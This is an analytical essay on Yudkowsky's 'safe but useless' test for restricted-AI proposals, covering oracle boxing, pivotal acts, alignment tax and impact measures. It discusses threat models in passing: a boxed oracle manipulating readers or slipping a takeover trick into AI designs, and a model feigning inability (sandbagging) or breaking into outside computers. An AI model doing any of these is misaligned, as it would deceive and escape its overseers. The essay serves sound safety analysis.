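# "Safe but useless": Yudkowsky's test for AI safety proposals

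## What the page says and what the argument assumes

"Safe but useless" is an objection in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It applies to proposals that would make an AI safe only by restricting it so much that nobody could do anything important with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the objection in *Safe but useless* (2016), an entry of fewer than four hundred words on Arbital, an online reference site. He last edited the entry on 8 June 2016, and a copy is now on the wiki of LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his earlier essays.

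In 2000, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky realized that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. It now argues for stopping all AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

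Arbital's makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words for it, mostly about alignment. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public entries to the LessWrong wiki because the old site barely loaded any more, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

### Scissors, clay and a rock

Yudkowsky words the charge in two ways, one for people who want safety and one for people who want results. The first is "This type of safety implies uselessness". The second, which he introduces with "conversely", is "any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe". This is the contrapositive of the first statement, not its converse: if everything safe is useless, then everything useful is unsafe. The two wordings therefore make the same claim, whereas the converse of a true statement can be false.

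Yudkowsky's complaint is about making AI safe by making it weak. The second wording sounds broader, as though no useful AI could ever be safe, which he doesn't believe. Arbital's original *Safe but useless* page sat under a parent entry called "Advanced safety", whose one-line summary describes a really safe agent as one that can do anything and chooses to do what its programmer wants. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, he says that none of the difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle.

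Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with scissors. Safety scissors may be only just sharp enough to cut paper, and someone who tries hard enough can still do damage with them. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but the scissors can then no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky says this is "no defense unless you can tell us something very useful" that people could do by cutting clay.

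Yudkowsky's one AI example follows the same pattern. He imagines an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, confined until it can only confirm that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. He grants that this is probably safe, but objects that nobody knows how to save the world with it.

At the end of the entry, Yudkowsky jokingly suggests that anyone who wants to study the matter mathematically should take a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent. A rock is the extreme case, and it would pass any safety test, so passing a safety test can't be enough to recommend a design.

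Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a longer companion entry, also uses a rock, with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, as an example of a trivially safe "AI". Its other example is Google Maps. Many people find Google Maps useful every day, so "useless" has a special sense in this argument. A cure for cancer doesn't count as useful in that sense either, because Arbital lists it among the events that are good for you but leave the alignment problem unchanged. A pivotal act does count. It is an action, usually one that people carry out using powerful AI, that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects.

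### Two thresholds

Let r be the tightness of a restriction, D(r) the danger that remains, and U(r) the good that people can still do with the AI. As r rises, D and U both fall. Set one threshold at the most danger that anyone should accept, and another at the least good that would make the AI worth having. The AI becomes safe at some tightness s, where D has fallen to the first threshold, and useless at some tightness t, where U has fallen below the second.

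If s < t, every setting between the two is safe and useful, so the proposal passes the test. The objection is that t ≤ s, meaning the AI becomes useless at or before the setting that makes it safe.

Even if weakening an AI reduces both its danger and its usefulness, it could become safe enough before it becomes useless. Real safety scissors are both safe enough and useful. Primary schools are full of them, they cut paper, and teachers aren't much bothered that a determined child could hurt somebody with them. So the metaphor is persuasive only if we can tolerate far less danger from AI than teachers do from scissors, or if AI is far more dangerous to begin with.

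Yudkowsky thinks AGI is far more dangerous than the blades in the page's metaphor, but he tolerates more risk than one might guess. In *AGI Ruin* he would accept an AGI that carries out some decisive engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. So he doesn't reject restricted AIs for falling short of perfect safety. His stricter requirement is for usefulness, where he asks for enough good to save the world.

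The picture also assumes that restriction varies along a single scale. Engineers can restrict an AI in many ways, and a clever restriction might remove most of the danger but little of the usefulness. Yudkowsky's reply in *AGI Ruin* is that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue ones. That seems right about abilities, but it is a weaker objection to restricting outputs. The restriction on his own theorem-checking oracle, for example, leaves the AI as clever as before but limits what can leave the box.

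Yudkowsky and the other contributors to Arbital took limited AI seriously. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a Task AGI, a generally capable AI that carries out limited jobs its operators assign, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie", and he calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own a "sovereign". An oracle is one kind of Task AGI. The contributors hoped that building a Task AGI instead of a sovereign would reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. In the symbols above, they were betting that s < t for at least one kind of restriction.

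One commenter on the entry objected to this bet on grounds very like the "useless" charge. The commenter wrote that a genie needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision, and that the extra effort could grow exponentially where those decisions depend on advice from other AIs that also need human decisions. In the commenter's view, the design would gain little safety and work at an incredible disadvantage. A defender of the genie answered that there was a better than even chance that a sovereign was a lot harder to build. They disagreed about where s and t lie, and both relied on judgement because neither had measurements.

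### Who has to show what

Yudkowsky requires anyone who offers a restricted AI as an answer to the danger to name something very useful that people could do with it. Until they do, the objection stands. He does not argue in the entry that t ≤ s for every possible restriction.

This makes the charge easy to bring, and a single good example is enough to defeat it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* says that a reader might think tomorrow of a spectacularly clever use for the theorem-checking oracle, in which case MIRI would reclassify the oracle as a high-priority line of research.

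This is a fair rule for discussion, since a person who claims to have dealt with a danger ought to be able to describe how. But "nobody knows how" is a statement about what people had thought of by 2016, and its strength as evidence depends on how hard they had looked. Yudkowsky later made the much stronger, unqualified claim that no AI too weak to be dangerous could do anything decisive. That claim needs its own defence, which isn't in the 2016 entry.

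### The missing premise

Yudkowsky asks how a restricted AI could save the world, but he doesn't say in the entry what the world needs saving from. If only one group could ever build advanced AI, and it chose to build the clay-cutting kind, AI would pose no danger to the world and the clay-cutter would be a small benefit. The step from "harmless" to "useless" therefore assumes that someone else will build a more dangerous AI.

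Arbital's *Pivotal act* fills the gap with an analogy. It responds to the argument that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AIs because that is what consumers want. Imagine a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards. Red aces are the good outcomes and black aces are the catastrophes. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or a special card stops it. A voice assistant is an ordinary card. However many of those turn up, the research process "will keep churning", and an ace is still coming.

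In a well-shuffled deck, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of aces that are red, however many other cards there are. If the deck has one red ace, nine black ones and 42 other cards, the chance is 10%. Adding a thousand more harmless cards leaves it at 10% and only delays the first ace, on average from around the fifth card to around the 96th.

On this picture, a harmless AI changes the date but not the odds. A pivotal card would raise the red share of the aces from 10% to 90%. Arbital's example is a Task AGI that uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, giving them centuries to work on alignment while weeks pass in the outside world. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but Arbital doesn't count it as pivotal.

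The comparison illustrates the premise but gives little reason to believe it. It assumes that harmless cards leave the aces as they are, and that nobody uses the longer wait to change them. Point 4 of *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to expect the aces to keep coming. The chips that train AI (GPUs) are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build something that could destroy the world. Yudkowsky estimates that five other actors will be able to do so two years after the first. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures, and elsewhere in the list the gap is six months, one year, or three years. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, only on others catching up soon enough to matter.

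In point 5 he connects this to the old charge, recalling that he used to call the problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He describes a conversation he evidently had many times, in which somebody asks why people don't use AI only for some task X, which seems safe. Sometimes he answers that X takes more powerful thinking than it appears to, and that a system capable of it would not be passively safe, that is, too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals. More often he answers that keeping to X won't prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later. He adds that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge, since "a sponge is very passively safe".

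The sponge example raises the same objection as the rock example, but more specifically. In 2016 Yudkowsky faulted the restricted AI because nobody could do enough good with it. By 2022 he took "enough good" to mean stopping the next AI builder.

### The argument in full

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. A restriction that makes an AI passively safe also narrows what people can do with it. This is the lesson of the scissors.
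2. Other developers will become able to build AI that could destroy the world, and sooner or later one of them will do so, unless something stops them or makes their systems safe. This comes from the deck of cards and from points 4 and 5 of *AGI Ruin*.
3. An AI is an answer to that danger only if people can use it to stop those developers, or to make a good outcome far more likely. This is the standard that Arbital sets with the term "pivotal act".
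4. For the restricted AI under discussion, nobody has named a use of that kind. This is the challenge in "Safe but useless".
5. Loosening the restriction far enough to allow such a use would also take away the passive safety. The scissors suggest this, and Yudkowsky argues for it in *AGI Ruin*.

The conclusion is that, as far as anyone can currently show, the restricted AI does not address the danger, and loosening the restrictions brings back the safety problem the proposer wanted to avoid.

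The conclusion should include the words "as far as anyone can show", because someone might still find the missing use. The claim about loosening looks stronger and nearly follows from the definitions, because a system that someone could use to stop every other AI project on Earth must, more or less, have the power to do serious harm. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The argument doesn't rule out an AI that is powerful and safe by design, which he wanted alignment researchers to work out how to build.

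The claim about other developers is less secure than it looks in the list, because it predicts what people will do, and people can agree to do otherwise. Yudkowsky barely allows for this in point 4, where he writes that restraint by the large actors only buys time unless hardware and software progress both stop across the whole Earth. MIRI is now trying to bring about something close to that exception. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. If governments signed such a treaty and it held, there would be no careless rival six months behind, so a weak, harmless AI would not need to save anyone.

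## The main example: an AI that can only confirm theorems

The theorem-checking oracle in "Safe but useless" comes from a longer dialogue by Yudkowsky, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. In the dialogue, Alice puts one restriction after another on a question-answering AI, and Bob looks for a way around each. Bob's objections are quick sketches, and nobody should take the result as a design for a secure system. The dialogue is more interesting for showing how much usefulness the AI loses with each new restriction.

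### From an oracle to a single bit

Alice starts with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. This restriction already makes the AI less useful, because an oracle can only give advice, and people have to carry it out. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while.

She then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for sending answers. This loses little, since the AI was only giving advice. Bob suspects that it could do something clever with the radio waves, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Now it can't answer questions about the machine it runs on, which makes it less useful to anyone studying how such machines behave.

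Bob next worries that the AI will manipulate the person who reads its answers, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. This is a serious restriction, because an AI that knows nothing about people can't help with medicine or economics, or with getting governments to sign a treaty. Bob replies that the AI might still work out a great deal about them from its own code. Alice then cuts the answers down to a few bits and controls when they arrive, so that a delay can't carry a message. The AI can no longer provide designs, explanations or plans, and can only pick among options that people have already written down.

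When Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits, Alice reasonably replies that she would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI. One bit could be very useful if the question was important enough and the answer was reliable. Alice seems to overlook that the AI doesn't know about humans, which would make it a poor judge of policy. Bob says that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with the wrong goals could use it to steer the world towards a hostile AI in the future. Keeping the answer short doesn't prevent this, since a false answer does more harm the more important the question is.

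So Alice gives up every question whose answer people can't check. In her final version, people choose a theorem in advance, the AI writes a proof from the ZF axioms, and a separate program checks the proof and outputs 1 or 0. Thermite then destroys the checker. A 1 means the theorem is provable, but a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof, perhaps because none exists, or because the AI couldn't find one or chose to withhold it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

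### Bob's reasons

Alice protests that they could ask about the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about a million.

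Bob asks how this would save the world. Alice says that the machine could advance mathematics more than humans would in two hundred years. He answers that she is adding one more thing to a big pool. The "Pivotal act" entry on Arbital explains that mathematics can help alignment research, but total mathematical progress has many other inputs, so the machine would probably have little effect on the odds of survival. The entry also lists a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as events that aren't pivotal.

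Bob also argues that Alice's box would help MIRI little, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". He says its researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want while being unsure whether it is true. In the institute's history this has "basically never happened", except for perhaps seven days at a time. If the box had existed from the beginning, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by only a week or a month.

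I think this is the stronger of the two complaints, though it rests on the experience of one small institute with an unusual style of research. It would apply even to an oracle that worked only on alignment, because researchers who can't say what they want proved have no use for a faster prover.

Alice then suggests letting the machine propose theorems, for instance by describing the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. This worries Bob a lot, because an AI that can outline a framework for building other AIs has many ways to influence them, and it might slip in a trick that later lets it take over. In terms of the two thresholds, the first loosening that would help MIRI is already too dangerous for Bob. His verdict depends on how likely such a trick is to get past people who have years to study the framework, but he doesn't say how likely that is.

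### What would change the verdict

The promise on Arbital to make the oracle a priority if somebody found a decisive use for it was apparently sincere. In September 2021 Yudkowsky said much the same to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. He told Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could carry out a pivotal act, that would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 LessWrong post, collects his remarks.

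His reason was that proving theorems might take a less dangerous kind of mind. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, another problem about whole numbers. People could then try to build a "shallow" mathematician, which would memorise enormous numbers of proof patterns by playing against itself and search through them very deeply, without abstracting as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, and he warned that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove one theorem on the way to another. He also said he wouldn't know how to build a world-saving theorem prover without killing everybody.

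A reader of the conversation asked why alignment itself couldn't be the theorem. The reader suggested that perhaps an AI could prove the existence of a function that takes a description of which actions lead to which outcomes, returns an action, and has the right safety properties.

One person replied with the example property "given a true description of the world, the function picks the best action". Such a function certainly exists, since it can look at every possible action and take the best one. Proving this doesn't help, because the hard work is describing the world, predicting what each action will do, and saying which results are good. In another reply, someone asked for a theorem that an AI would put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Anyone who could state it would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

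These replies seem right about theorems of the form "this AI is safe", but they are less convincing about smaller theorems on parts of an AI. The first respondent acknowledged that some simple mathematical question might be central to a pivotal act. Nobody had found such a question or seemed to be trying very hard to find one.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* is the one worked attempt to name a use. The plan has three steps:

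1. Use the AI to make a very large amount of money, $100 billion or more, from finance, computer science, materials science and other fields where a proof might be worth something.
2. Spend it on an international intelligence organisation that watches for dangerous AGI research. The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so this is affordable. The AI would help by attacking common forms of cryptography.
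3. Persuade the researchers to stop, and support the enforcement of an international ban.

The AI in this plan shows people its proofs, so it is a looser machine than Alice's. Still, yes-or-no answers can add up. To find a prime factor 1,024 binary digits long, a codebreaker could ask whether the number has a factor below some value, halve the range, and repeat about a thousand times, provided the AI could prove each answer. (Alice would get through a lot of thermite.)

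A commenter replied that this "does not look like a plan to me, it looks like two!" One is to make a lot of money, and the other is to save the world with a lot of money. The post's author agreed, and added that a very rich backer could pay for the second plan without waiting for any AI. I think the reply is decisive. The ban is the step that deals with the danger, and the author admitted giving it much less thought. MIRI now proposes a similar treaty that doesn't involve an oracle.

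### The Riemann hypothesis falls

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, answered Alice's question by releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He published it without a readable version, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge patiently prompted an unreleased model, and that the AI's written explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages.

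The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, vouched for the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for "full confidence":

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
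- Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with them. Bob would have approved.

For a few days, then, mathematicians had roughly what the oracle would have given them. They knew that a theorem they had chosen long before was true, and they had no explanation that a person could read. (Lean's rules aren't quite the ZF axioms, but that hardly matters for the comparison.)

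The explanation is still incomplete. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for humans reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of a key arithmetic bound.

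Bob's view of the theorem's usefulness has held up so far. The proof confirmed hundreds of results that mathematicians had derived by assuming the hypothesis was true. But Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects it to change few people's lives. He also compares it to understanding the atom before nuclear power existed, so he doesn't rule out a later use.

In other ways the real case is very different from Alice's box. Claude is a general-purpose model, and nobody restricted its output to one bit. It worked with Alpöge for months, and he published the whole proof. By his account, he guided them to the right setting, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis, found a related result that nobody had asked for, and offered to write it up as a paper. Bob drew the line at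 a machine that comes up with its own theorems, and Claude had already done that in the earlier attempt.

### An unimportant theorem and an alarming proof

Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though Arbital had ranked the theorem with a cure for cancer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

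The two judgements are compatible because Arbital's was about the output, a true statement about prime numbers, while the alarm is about the capability of the system that produced it.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, uses an earlier post by Yudkowsky to show that he had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. The alarm is harder to reconcile with what he told Ngo in 2021, that a shallow system might prove a theorem just out of human reach without becoming dangerous in general. If so, a famous proof is weak evidence of danger on its own, and the alarm has to be based on the kind of system that found it. Yudkowsky has a fair case here, since Claude, unlike the shallow mathematician, is the sort of general system he feared.

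How far the skill carries over is an open question. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks Yudkowsky may be right but that this kind of intelligence may not reach far beyond mathematics and code. AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be some comfort, though improving AI is itself largely a matter of mathematics and code. People also haven't been good at guessing what AI can't do yet. In July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it around 2035.

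Snider accepts that AI research may now speed up, but he doesn't think people should become more pessimistic about surviving it. In his view, AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world, and this order is lucky for safety. He also says Claude was trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. He doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had pretended the problem was beyond it. He hopes a model like this can do safety research too.

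A commenter called Random Developer replied that this depends on whether there is anything for such research to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If lasting alignment is much harder, or impossible, the world has gained a superb assistant for building stronger AI and may still be very far from making it safe. Another commenter asked how research differs from real-world autonomy.

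I side with the reply. Claude's good conduct on this project is real evidence, but it comes from a task where Lean could catch any false step, and nobody has an equivalent checker for alignment. Snider's reassurance also rests partly on security measures, which he expects would have stopped Claude if it had tried to break into Harvard's computers to get somebody else's solution. That is a reason to trust the security measures more than Claude.

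### Cheap proofs, scarce questions

In May 2026, six months before the proof, Yudhister Kumar made a more careful case on LessWrong that mathematical AI could help alignment. He expected AI to be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could automate AI research. In the meantime, people's ability to check AI systems rigorously would grow faster than the systems' abilities. He argued that guarantees matter most if alignment is hard, and that they would soon be easy to produce. Tools for writing precise specifications, and organisations able to use them, would be scarce. He thought that almost nobody was building anything that could turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety.

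Several commenters answered much as Bob had. One wrote that there are currently "basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much" with the situation, and that turning a problem into mathematics is usually most of the work of solving it. Another thought that alignment needs better concepts more than it needs more proof-based guarantees. A third pointed out that good theory can also make AI more capable, for example by suggesting better training methods.

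Kumar conceded that some questions, such as those about moral values, are too far from a precise form to be worth attempting yet. He thought others were closer, including how to break a neural network down into understandable circuits. In answer to Bob's point about thinking up theorems, he said that theorists invent a definition, work out what follows from it, and discard it if the consequences are wrong. When working out the consequences takes little effort, they can try many more definitions.

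That seems right to me, and it suggests that Bob's estimate of a "week or a month" was too low, at least for a machine that people can consult all day. But this doesn't make the machine pivotal, because faster theory is only one input among many, and somebody still has to think of the definition.

Mathematicians looking for useful work have since faced the same shortage. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one commenter calls many of the open alignment problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a working mathematician agrees. Another participant has started a public collection of safety problems for mathematicians, for which Claude and GPT generated more than a hundred pages of problems in eight research agendas.

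## How the test is used to choose research problems

The Arbital entry on pivotal acts describes the problem for designers of limited AI as finding a pivotal act for which an AI that did little else would be "a whole lot safer to build". The act has to be big enough to matter, but narrow enough for the AI to perform without its most dangerous abilities. Few acts fit, because most interesting jobs require general intelligence and many goals are safe to pursue only if the AI understands complicated human values.

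The AI that uploads fifty researchers is Arbital's most detailed attempt at an answer. Its makers stop it from modelling human minds in great detail, which should make it worse at manipulating people. It doesn't need such models for the job, because it can still build molecular machinery and can work out how to scan and run a brain without simulating whole brains as practice.

Arbital sorts a number of other examples:

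| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Could be pivotal | Making the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than anyone alive today; preventing all hostile superintelligences, even temporarily; nanotechnology that leads directly to either |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not pivotal | Making a billion dollars on the stock market; a very expensive, unreliable way to add 5 IQ points |

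Smarter humans appear in all three rows, so the size of the effect matters more than the kind of project. The treaty that MIRI now proposes is a more modest version of the world government, so it might have been only a borderline case on MIRI's own researchers' list.

### Robotic cars and the common pool

Arbital describes a hypothetical funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". This tempts researchers to propose papers they know they can finish. One paper might study how robotic cars put truck drivers out of work, and another might study who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. These harms are real, but preventing them would not reduce the danger that worried the funder.

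An applicant could reply that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Arbital accepts that the effect may not be zero, but objects that friendliness between nations depends on so many other things that one more contribution hardly changes it. Similar arguments would make almost anything relevant to saving the world, since Google Maps could help researchers drive to work faster and someone could use the painted rock to smash a hostile superintelligence's chassis.

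Arbital calls this a bait-and-switch because the applicant attracts interest by talking about extinction and then works on something else. It also calls the choice understandable, since the hardest problems are scary and a researcher may get nowhere with them. But even if one hard problem is hopeless, the robotic-cars paper is the right choice only if no other neglected problem is more worthwhile.

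This reasoning works well against proposals that depend on a long chain of weak links, but applied strictly it would also count against much alignment research, since a single paper on AI goals is also one input among many. Someone defending such a paper has to argue that the pool of alignment research is small and affects the outcome more directly. This was easier to argue in 2016, before the big AI companies had large alignment teams.

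### Bob's comparison in numbers

Arbital says nobody would need these rules of thumb if people could put reliable numbers on each project's effect. Nobody can do that, but invented numbers can still show what the test assumes.

In the theorem-checking dialogue, Bob compares an oracle with a genie, or Task AGI. He asks how much safer or easier to build the oracle is, and how much of their chance to end the danger its builders give up by choosing it. If the oracle is only 0.01% safer, the trade is clearly bad. An oracle that answers by writing the code for a genie is as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely.

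Let p be the probability that a system is safe, and q the probability that it ends the danger if it is safe. Let b be the background survival chance, meaning the probability that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe if the project changes nothing. Assume that an unsafe system always causes a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then

p × (q + (1 − q) × b)

because a safe system either ends the danger or leaves the world with its background chance. All the values of p and q below are made up.

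| Design | p | q | Survival | b = 0 | b = 2% | b = 10% | b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task AGI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.05b | 5% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Oracle | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 + 0.882b | 1.8% | 3.6% | 10.6% | 45.9% |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | b | 0% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

When b is zero, each proposal's score is just p times q. The oracle is nine times as likely as the Task AGI to be safe but only one twenty-fifth as likely to end the danger, so the Task AGI scores higher, even though it causes a catastrophe nine times out of ten. The oracle outscores the Task AGI once b exceeds about 3.8%, and the rock outscores the Task AGI once b exceeds about 5.3%. Above about 15%, the rock also outscores the oracle, because the oracle's one-in-ten chance of disaster outweighs its small chance of saving the world.

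So the test's ranking depends on b being close to zero, where the world is almost certainly lost and a harmless AI preserves almost nothing. If the world has a decent chance of surviving, a dangerous attempt to save it can destroy that chance.

The result also depends on how safe the powerful design is. The risk Yudkowsky would accept in *AGI Ruin* corresponds roughly to a p of at least one half. With p at one half and q unchanged, the Task AGI beats the rock as long as b is below one third.

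Researchers disagree greatly about b. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), the AI safety researcher gave an extremely rough 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without further intervention by people focused on the long-term future. If b were 90%, building this Task AGI would cut the chance of survival to 9.5%.

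### Christiano's alignment tax

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, uses a different standard, comparing a safe design with the unsafe AI that somebody could build instead. The "alignment tax" is whatever is given up to make a system aligned, such as developers' time, computing and performance. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system removes all of its performance, as with the scissors wrapped in foam rubber.

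In his 2017 essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asked that safe methods impose "minimal overhead, performance penalties, or restrictions compared to malign AI". He worried that a country that held back its AI industry to be careful would fall behind a less careful one. International coordination could prevent that, but it becomes harder as the disadvantages of safe methods grow. Researchers can therefore help by reducing those disadvantages, and governments and companies can help by being willing to accept them.

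Christiano's standard and Arbital's can give opposite answers, although Christiano's sounds close to Yudkowsky's worry about careless rivals. Google Maps has essentially no alignment tax, but it fails Arbital's standard because it isn't pivotal. A Task AGI that needed five times as much computing as an unsafe rival would do badly on Christiano's standard, but it could still pass Arbital's if its builders were far enough ahead to use it before anyone caught up.

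The difference comes from the two sides' goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI aimed to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano just wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. He was also less pessimistic. In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Someone with that view would find making safety practical enough for everyone to adopt more attractive than a desperate gamble.

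Choosing problems without the test also leads to different research. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at a 2016 post in which Christiano argued for studying AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, because people might well build such a system and nobody would know how to align it. He didn't need to name a pivotal act first.

The alignment tax might even be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that a safety technique could improve other abilities so much that even greedy companies would have to adopt it, which would solve the adoption problem. A follower of Yudkowsky would answer that such a technique also makes AI more powerful, and that it may work on today's systems but fail on later ones.

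### Shah's three-way conflict

Shah raised a related problem with "impact measures", which score how much an AI's actions change the world so that its designers can penalise large side effects. In 2018 Alex Turner proposed one that penalises actions for changing the AI's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and let the AI do useful things all at once.

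Safety and independence from human values are easy to achieve together if the AI doesn't have to be useful. A measure that scores every action as too harmful needs no information about human values and prevents the AI from causing a catastrophe, but the AI then does nothing, like the rock. Shah wrote in 2019 that designers were clearly aiming for safety and independence from values, but usually had little to say about usefulness.

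Impact is hard to measure without considering values, because the physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Steering a hurricane into a major city should count as a side effect, but many other changes to the weather don't matter to anyone. Filan (2021) raised this problem with Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, and she agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably can't ignore what people value.

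Shah's example of a useful task was designing a robot to care for the elderly. He tentatively claimed that Turner's measure would either rule out this task or let through some catastrophic plan. This standard of usefulness is much lower than Arbital's, since an elder-care robot wouldn't save the world. If Shah was right, an AI restricted by these measures would have trouble doing even ordinary useful work safely, let alone a pivotal act.

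Turner replied that it's often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". Shah agreed that he had worded his claim too strongly. He wanted anyone making a new proposal to explain why his argument didn't apply to it. This puts the burden of proof on the designer, as Yudkowsky does, without claiming that every possible design must fail.

Turner also questioned the usefulness of his own work. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he spent five minutes listing reasons why even a complete solution might not help. One was that people need a way to reach a good and stable future, and it wasn't clear how impact measures would get them there.

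### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads one of the best-known current attempts to build a restricted AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea.

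Bengio's proposed AI is an oracle in this report's terms, but he argues for its safety differently than Alice does. Alice assumes that her AI may be hostile and tries to limit what gets out of the box. Bengio wants an AI with no goals of its own, so that it has no reason to give a misleading answer. If that works, the system could give long, detailed answers and be far more useful than Alice's.

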